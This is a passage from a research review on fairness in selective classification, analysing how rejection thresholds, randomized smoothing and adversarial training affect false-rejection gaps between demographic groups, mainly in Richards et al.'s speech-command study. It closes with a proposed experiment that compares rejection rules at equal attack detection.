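Sufficiency gave the smallest gap on all four datasets and lowered accuracy only on Adult, the income dataset Rivas and Frank also used. For that test, *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a strong bias, so ordinary data might show a smaller gap and a smaller loss of accuracy. The experiments also involve no attacks, and a score calibrated on clean inputs can still be badly wrong on adversarial ones.

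### Abstaining under fairness constraints

A developer can instead fix each group's rejection rate in advance. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) minimizes the error rate among labeled inputs under two constraints. The classifier must label a chosen share of each group, and every group must have the same rate of positive predictions among its labeled inputs.

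With two labels, an ordinary classifier is least certain when the probability of a positive label is close to 50%, so Chow's rule rejects inputs whose probability falls in an interval around that value. Schreuder and Chzhen proved that the best classifier under their constraints also rejects an interval, but that the interval's center and width can differ between groups. Requiring equal positive rates moves the center, and both constraints affect the width.

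The algorithm adjusts the output of an existing classifier and needs no retraining. It uses extra examples from each group, but these don't need correct labels, which makes it easier to collect enough from a small group. With enough examples, the constraints hold approximately even if the original classifier is poor, although that classifier's accuracy still affects the error rate. The system needs each person's group label when in use.

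Schreuder and Chzhen report that moderate rejection rates let a classifier meet the fairness constraint without the usual loss of accuracy. The classifier avoids that loss by rejecting difficult cases, which someone else must then decide. The constraints do not account for attacks. Equalizing rejection rates for A and B on clean data could require the same lower threshold for B that let through more than twice as many attacks.

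*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that abstaining on low confidence penalizes small subgroups, because the model is uncertain about them only because it has little data on them. Its method gives a small subgroup a prediction consistent with the broader group it belongs to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This avoids many refusals, but it could mislabel a small subgroup that differs from the broader group.

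### When a person decides the rejected cases

Sending rejected inputs to a human reviewer reduces harm only if the reviewer labels them more accurately than the classifier would have. In the example, 80 clean inputs from B have scores between −0.77 and 0, and the classifier would mislabel 30 of them. A reviewer who gets 10% wrong would make 8 errors, so rejection would prevent 22 errors but delay 80 decisions. A reviewer who gets half wrong would make 40 errors, so B would have 10 more errors as well as the delays.

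Any reviewer bias also falls mostly on the group with more rejections. If equal numbers of clean inputs come from A and B, the common threshold sends 20 from A and 100 from B to the reviewer. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that people treat these cases accurately and fairly, and warn developers not to overlook that assumption. They also suggest that a developer might deliberately send more cases from a disadvantaged group to human experts. This makes sense if the expert has better information, for example because a doctor can order another test, but not if review means a long wait or a less careful decision.

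Learning to defer, a 2018 method by Madras and colleagues, accounts for the reviewer's own errors and biases when the model decides which cases to pass on. According to Schreuder and Chzhen, the method doesn't directly control how many cases the model passes on, so it could overload the reviewers.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses a model's uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve. For example, a lender could set a strict threshold for one neighborhood and leave applications from there waiting for review, without formally refusing a loan.

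## Does more sampling make rejection fairer? Evidence from speech recognition

More sampling makes false rejections rarer for everyone, which also shrinks the gaps between groups, but nobody has shown that the gaps stay small when the system must also stop attacks. The main evidence comes from *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses* (Richards, Raff and Matuszek, 2023), which tested defenses for systems that recognize spoken commands. It compared neural rejection, which measures how far an input lies from the training data, with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. It recommends rejection methods that use sampling, because more noisy copies reduce unfair false rejections.

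The motivating example is a worker who gives spoken commands to a robot arm. The manufacturer adds a rejection rule so that the arm ignores malicious audio, but the rule keeps rejecting commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents. A rejection can also be dangerous, for example if the command was "pause".

### Two sets of spoken words

The first dataset, AudioMNIST, contains recordings of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. Richards and colleagues split each person's recordings into training, validation and test sets, so every test speaker also appears in the training data. Most of the speakers are men in their twenties with German accents.

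The second dataset comes from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers. It has 13 words ("hey", "yes", "no" and the ten digits), with 15,115 recordings for training and 7,640 for testing. No test speaker appears in the training set. In the training set, 71% of the recordings come from men and 25% from women. There are 14 accents, and 47% of the speech has a United States accent. Dividing the test set by gender, accent and age together gives 49 groups, 14 of which don't occur in the training set.

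Speakers in both datasets reported their own age, gender and accent. For testing fairness, Richards and colleagues prefer speech recognition to the common task of guessing gender from a face, because a speaker's group is separate from what the network has to recognize.

### Measuring areas instead of single thresholds

For robustness training, Richards and colleagues attack each group's recordings at several budgets ε and calculate the area under the curve of accuracy against budget:

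$$\text{AUC}_{\text{acc}}(s)=\int_{\varepsilon_{\min}}^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\Pr\big(f(x+\delta_\varepsilon)=y\mid x\in s\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here s is a group and δ_ε is the attack found at budget ε. Defense parity is the paper's name for the difference between the largest and smallest group areas, although a larger value means less equal protection.

For rejection, they use clean recordings only and calculate the area under the curve of false rejections against the threshold α:

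$$\text{AUC}_{\text{FPR}}(s)=\int_{0.001}^{1}\Pr\big(f^*_\alpha(x)=\bot\mid x\in s\big)\,d\alpha$$

The system f* returns either a word or ⊥. The thresholds run from 0.001 to 1, so this area is almost exactly the group's average false rejection rate over all thresholds. The gap is again the largest group area minus the smallest.

A network that guesses at random can have a larger accuracy area than one that works well at small attack budgets. The budgets run from 0.0001 to 0.3, so two thirds of the range lies above 0.1, where hardly any of the networks work. A network with 80% accuracy up to a budget of 0.01 and 0% beyond it would have an area of 0.008, while one that guesses at random among ten digits has an area of 0.03. Richards and colleagues therefore removed the networks that had learned nothing.

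### Robustness training and the gaps between groups

Richards and colleagues trained 40 networks on each dataset. All use one of two versions of M5, a small network that takes the raw sound wave as input. One version has batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network during training. The other omits it and has a different activation function, changes that earlier work had found to improve robustness. They combined each version with four levels of noise augmentation, including none, and with either ordinary training or adversarial training at one of four budgets. They calculated how strongly each defense correlated with the gaps, leaving out 15 failed networks on AudioMNIST and 6 on Common Voice.

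On AudioMNIST, adversarial training was associated with smaller gaps between accents and between age groups. On Common Voice, it was associated with larger gaps for accent, age and gender, especially for age. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps all groups only when the model is used on the same speakers it was trained on. Omitting batch normalization was associated with larger gaps on both datasets. Noise augmentation was only weakly correlated with the gaps.

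The average performance of the networks suggests a simpler explanation for much of this. The table gives four networks with batch normalization.

| Training | Common Voice, clean accuracy | Common Voice, accuracy area | AudioMNIST, clean accuracy | AudioMNIST, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0003 | 99.8% | 0.0009 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 84.6% | 0.0016 | 98.3% | 0.0005 |
| Adversarial, budget 0.001 | 83.2% | 0.0040 | 94.7% | 0.0018 |
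| Adversarial, budget 0.01, with noise of 0.05 | 71.1% | 0.0282 | 12.9% | 0.0118 |

On Common Voice, the ordinary network has almost no accuracy under attack, so every large group must have an area close to zero. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.01 makes the area about 85 times as large, so groups can differ by much more. The larger gap could mean that every group gained and some gained more.

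On AudioMNIST, strong adversarial training made most networks fail. Even after the failed networks were excluded, at least five of the remaining adversarially trained networks labeled fewer than 30% of clean recordings correctly. The correlation doesn't establish that adversarial training protects known speakers more equally, because a network that performs badly for everyone can also have small gaps between groups.

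The two datasets also differ in size, recording conditions and how evenly they cover their speakers. Researchers could test the explanation about known and new speakers by splitting Common Voice twice, once with the same people in training and test and once with different people.

### Is noise a fair route to robustness?

Richards and colleagues argue that noise augmentation offers a path to fair robustness because it generally improves accuracy under attack and is not strongly correlated with the gaps between groups, but both premises are doubtful.

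Noise raised the accuracy area on Common Voice at every level and for both versions of the network. But without adversarial training, the largest area was 0.0057, or an average accuracy of about 2% over the attack budgets. On AudioMNIST, noise alone lowered the area in all six comparisons. For the version without batch normalization, the area fell from 0.0237 with no noise to 0.0019 at the highest noise level.

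A weak correlation is also poor evidence that noise is fair. With 25 networks left on AudioMNIST, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and with 34 on Common Voice, stronger than about 0.34, even if the networks are treated as independent. The results show no clear harm from noise, but they don't show that it benefits all groups equally. Richards and colleagues also acknowledge that the relationship may not be linear, and a correlation coefficient can miss a level of noise that helps.

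### False rejections by gender, age and accent

For the rejection tests, Richards and colleagues did not use adversarial training. Neural rejection used an ordinary M5 network, and smoothing used one trained with noise of σ = 0.1. They varied the number of noisy copies from 10 to 10,000. The table gives the results on Common Voice.

| Defense | Overall false-rejection area | Gender gap | Age gap | Accent gap |
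|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | 0.337 | 0.014 | 0.101 | 0.273 |
| Smoothing, largest values | 0.116 | 0.069 | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| Smoothing, smallest values | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Smoothing had its smallest gaps between groups with many copies. From 1,000 copies on, its gaps were smaller than those of neural rejection for gender, age and accent. With few copies, only its accent gap was smaller; its gender gap of 0.069 was about five times that of neural rejection, and its age gap was slightly larger than neural rejection's.

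On AudioMNIST, the overall area was 0.005 for neural rejection and fell from 0.074 to 0.001 for smoothing. Neural rejection still treated accents unequally, even though every speaker was in the training data. Richards and Matuszek (2023) had expected, in the companion paper *Machine Learning Security as a Source of Unfairness in Human-Robot Interaction*, that people unlike those in the training data would face rejection. The AudioMNIST result suggests that including a person's voice in training isn't enough to prevent unequal treatment.

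Richards and colleagues also checked whether groups with more training recordings had fewer false rejections. With smoothing they did, and the correlations averaged −0.81 for gender, −0.43 for age and −0.65 for accent. With neural rejection the averages were 0.69, −0.32 and −0.04. The gender figures mean little because they rest on three groups. For accent, the difference suggests that smoothing's rejections depend more than neural rejection's on how well the training data represent a group. This is a reason to collect more recordings from small groups, and it casts some doubt on the idea that sampling alone corrects for a group's small numbers.

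### What the false-rejection area measures

For smoothing, a group's area is almost exactly its mean p-value, because the system abstains whenever the p-value of the vote exceeds α. For example, the system rejects a recording with a p-value of 0.3 at every threshold below 0.3 and accepts it at every threshold above, so the area for that recording is about 0.3. The group's area is the average over its recordings.

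More copies lower this mean for any recording that isn't an exact tie. Suppose the network gives the correct word for 90% of the noisy copies of each recording from group A and 70% of the copies of each recording from group B, and gives a single wrong word for the rest. With ten copies, the mean p-values are about 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B, a gap of 0.34. With 100 copies, the gap is only about 0.004, although the network still mislabels three times as many noisy copies from B as from A.

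Most of the 1,000 equally spaced thresholds in this average are also lax, with 950 above 0.05. At α = 0.5, seven votes out of ten are enough for the system to return a word. At α = 0.001, the system never returns a word from ten copies, and the gaps are zero because nobody can use it.

For neural rejection, the threshold applies to the probability of the most likely word, so each recording contributes 1 minus that probability to the area. An overall area of 0.337 means that this probability averaged about 66%. A low α makes smoothing strict and neural rejection lax. Comparing the two areas therefore means comparing a p-value with a lack of confidence, and nothing ensures that the two systems are equally secure.

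### Why the gaps had to shrink

Let φ_g be the false rejection rate of group g, w_g its share of the clean recordings and φ the overall rate. Since no rate can be negative,

$$\max_g\varphi_g-\min_g\varphi_g\;\le\;\max_g\varphi_g,\qquad \varphi_g\le\frac{\varphi}{w_g}$$

The gap between groups' rejection rates can't exceed the highest group rate, and a group's rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of the recordings. The same limits apply to the areas. If the overall area is 0.001, a group that supplies a quarter of the recordings has an area of at most 0.004. Once smoothing rejected almost nothing, the gap between men and women could not be large. The limit is weaker for small groups, and a group that supplies 1% of the recordings could still have an area of 0.1.

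Smoothing's gaps grew relative to the overall area. Its gender gap was about 0.6 times the overall area at the largest values and about twice at the smallest. For accent, the ratio rose from about 1.5 to about 3. The smallest figures are heavily rounded, but both ratios rose even under the rounding most favorable to smoothing. Neural rejection was the most even by this measure, with ratios of 0.04 for gender and 0.8 for accent.

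Ratios shouldn't decide whether more sampling is fairer either. A person cares more about a fall in refusals from 18% to 0.3% than about a ratio, and if smoothing gave the same protection at every number of copies, using more copies would be a real improvement. But using more copies also reduces the rejection of attacked inputs, and Richards and colleagues measured rejection only on clean inputs, listing the ability to reject adversarial examples as future work. Richards's thesis, *Assurance of Machine Learning for Human-Robot Interaction*, goes further and concludes that rejection with sampling can achieve a better balance between robustness, performance and equity, but the rejection results in the 2023 paper can't support the part about robustness.

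A developer can similarly shrink the gaps of neural rejection by lowering its threshold. The most likely of the 13 words always has a probability of at least 7.7%, so a threshold below that rejects nobody and has no gap. Richards and colleagues write that neural rejection has no adjustment comparable to the number of copies, but this is true only because they average over all its thresholds.

Despite this criticism, smoothing has an advantage. It doesn't depend on abstaining as neural rejection does, because its protection comes mainly from the vote, which can keep the correct word in the lead under attack. Its fairness therefore depends on the words the system returns. The M5 network trained with noise of 0.1 mislabeled about 15% of clean Common Voice recordings. If the vote makes a similar number of errors, a system that rejects almost nothing will act on nearly all of them, and Richards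 and colleagues don't report how those errors divide between groups. Mohapatra and colleagues found that more smoothing noise widens accuracy gaps between image classes, so equal accuracy between speakers would need a separate test.

### Many small groups make a gap look larger

Accent had the largest gap in most comparisons, followed by age and then gender. This order may be partly due to the number and size of the groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated classifiers with known accuracy in each group and found that the difference between the highest and lowest measured values overstates the true gap on average. With the same number of people, the overstatement grew as the number of groups increased.

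Suppose a system's true rejection rate for clean recordings is 5% in every group, and each group has 50 test recordings. By chance alone, the measured gap between the highest and lowest group rates would average about 5 percentage points with three groups and about 10 with 14. Common Voice has three gender categories in its training set and 14 accents, some of them rare. AudioMNIST has only 60 speakers, most with German accents, so results for any other accent group may reflect just a few speakers.

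Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance would produce:

$$\widehat V=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Y_k-\bar Y)^2-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\sigma_k^2$$

Y_k is the measured rate in group k, Ȳ is the average over the K groups, and σ̂_k is the standard error of Y_k. Calculating an uncertainty range by resampling the data requires a second correction, because resampling adds its own chance variation. In simulations, 95% ranges contained the true value at most 15% of the time without any correction and at least 93% of the time with both corrections.

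This doesn't explain away the large accent gap of 0.273 for neural rejection, but it makes the order of accent, age and gender uncertain. Differences between gaps of 0.002 and 0.004 mean little without error bars.

### Other evidence since 2023

No replication of the speech study seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later work on speech has measured gaps between groups under attack, but only in systems without a reject option.

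In the closest study, *ACES*, Parekh (2026) attacked Wav2Vec2, a network that transcribes whole sentences, using 100 Common Voice recordings from each of seven accents. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. An attack too faint to hear widened the gap in this rate between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 29.7 percentage points. Error rates rose from 19.4% to 28.4% for United States accents and from 39.8% to 58.1% for Malaysian ones. Both rates grew by about 46%, so the absolute gap between these two accents widened but their ratio stayed about the same. Parekh also tried to remove accent information from the network's internal activity, which slightly raised both the average error rate and the gap on clean speech.

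Results for gender vary between datasets. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) reports that speech recognizers on average made relatively more errors on women's speech in LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and relatively more on men's speech in Common Voice. Attacks on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, raised errors on LibriSpeech much more for women than for men. A small gender gap on Common Voice is therefore weak evidence about the gap in other recordings.

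Outside speech recognition, *FairlyUncertain* (2024) tested abstention on tabular data such as income records. Abstaining reduced the error rate but didn't make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. On five of six fairness measures, the best method was one that never abstained.

### An experiment at equal detection

To test whether sampling makes rejection fairer, researchers would have to compare the groups' false rejections in systems that stop the same share of attacks. An example with groups A and B shows how much matching the systems this way can change the answer. As before, the system transcribes 90% of the noisy copies of a clean recording as the correct word in A and 70% in B. In both groups, the attack makes it transcribe either 60% or 75% of the copies as one wrong word.

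| Noisy copies | Votes needed to return a word | Attacked copies with the wrong word | Attacks rejected | Clean A rejected | Clean B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 60% | 91% | 0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 553 | 60% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 621 | 60% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 81 | 75% | 90% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 768 | 75% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows use the binomial test with α = 0.001. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies removes the 22-point gap, but the system also stops rejecting attacks. In the third row, the system requires more votes so that it again rejects 91% of attacks, and the gap stays at zero. The larger sample helps group B because it separates a true share of 70% from one of 60% more reliably.

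Extra copies do not help against the stronger attack. Attacked recordings have clearer votes than clean recordings from B, so any rule that rejects most attacks must also reject nearly all clean recordings from B. More sampling reduces the random variation in the vote but does not change the underlying vote shares. It can make rejection fairer only if an informed attacker cannot push the vote above the level that a group's clean speech normally reaches.

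An experiment on real speech could go as follows:

1. Use different speakers for training, for setting thresholds and for testing. One candidate dataset is Fair-Speech, described by Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. It has about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, who reported their age, gender, ethnicity, location and whether they consider themselves native English speakers. Researchers would first have to sort the commands into a fixed list of labels.
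2. Train one network with noise and apply each rejection rule to it. The rules should include a plain confidence threshold, neural rejection, and smoothing with 10 to 10,000 copies and an adjustable vote requirement.
3. Attack each version separately, with full knowledge of its rule. Against neural rejection, the attack should raise the wrong word's final score. Against smoothing, it should raise the wrong word's probability averaged over many fresh noisy copies. The search should continue until its success rate stops rising in every group.
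4. Set each threshold so that the system stops the same share of attacks, for example 90%. An attack counts as stopped if the system rejects the recording or still returns the correct word. The attack has to run again whenever the threshold changes.
5. For each group, report clean recordings rejected, clean recordings mislabeled, and attacks that get a wrong word accepted. Two systems that stop 90% of attacks overall can still protect a particular group very differently.

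Fixing the detection rate has a precedent in deepfake research. *FairReL* (2026) sets a detector's threshold to catch 90% of fake faces in a validation set, then compares false positive rates between groups. For speech, some rules may be unable to catch 90% of informed attacks without rejecting most honest speakers. In that case, researchers should report the failure and compare the rules at a lower detection rate.

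When Jin and colleagues tested smoothing against attacks on privacy, they made the system always return a label so that an attack could not fail merely because the system refused to answer. In a test of rejection, however, refusing is part of the defense, so the share of honest speakers refused has to be reported with every figure for attacks stopped.

The experiment would need more speech from small groups than Common Voice's test set provides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 2% and 5%, researchers need about 600 independent recordings from each group. For 14 accents, they would need 8,400 recordings, but the whole test set has 7,640. Recordings by the same person aren't independent, so researchers would need more than 8,400, and they should compute error bars by resampling speakers rather than individual recordings.
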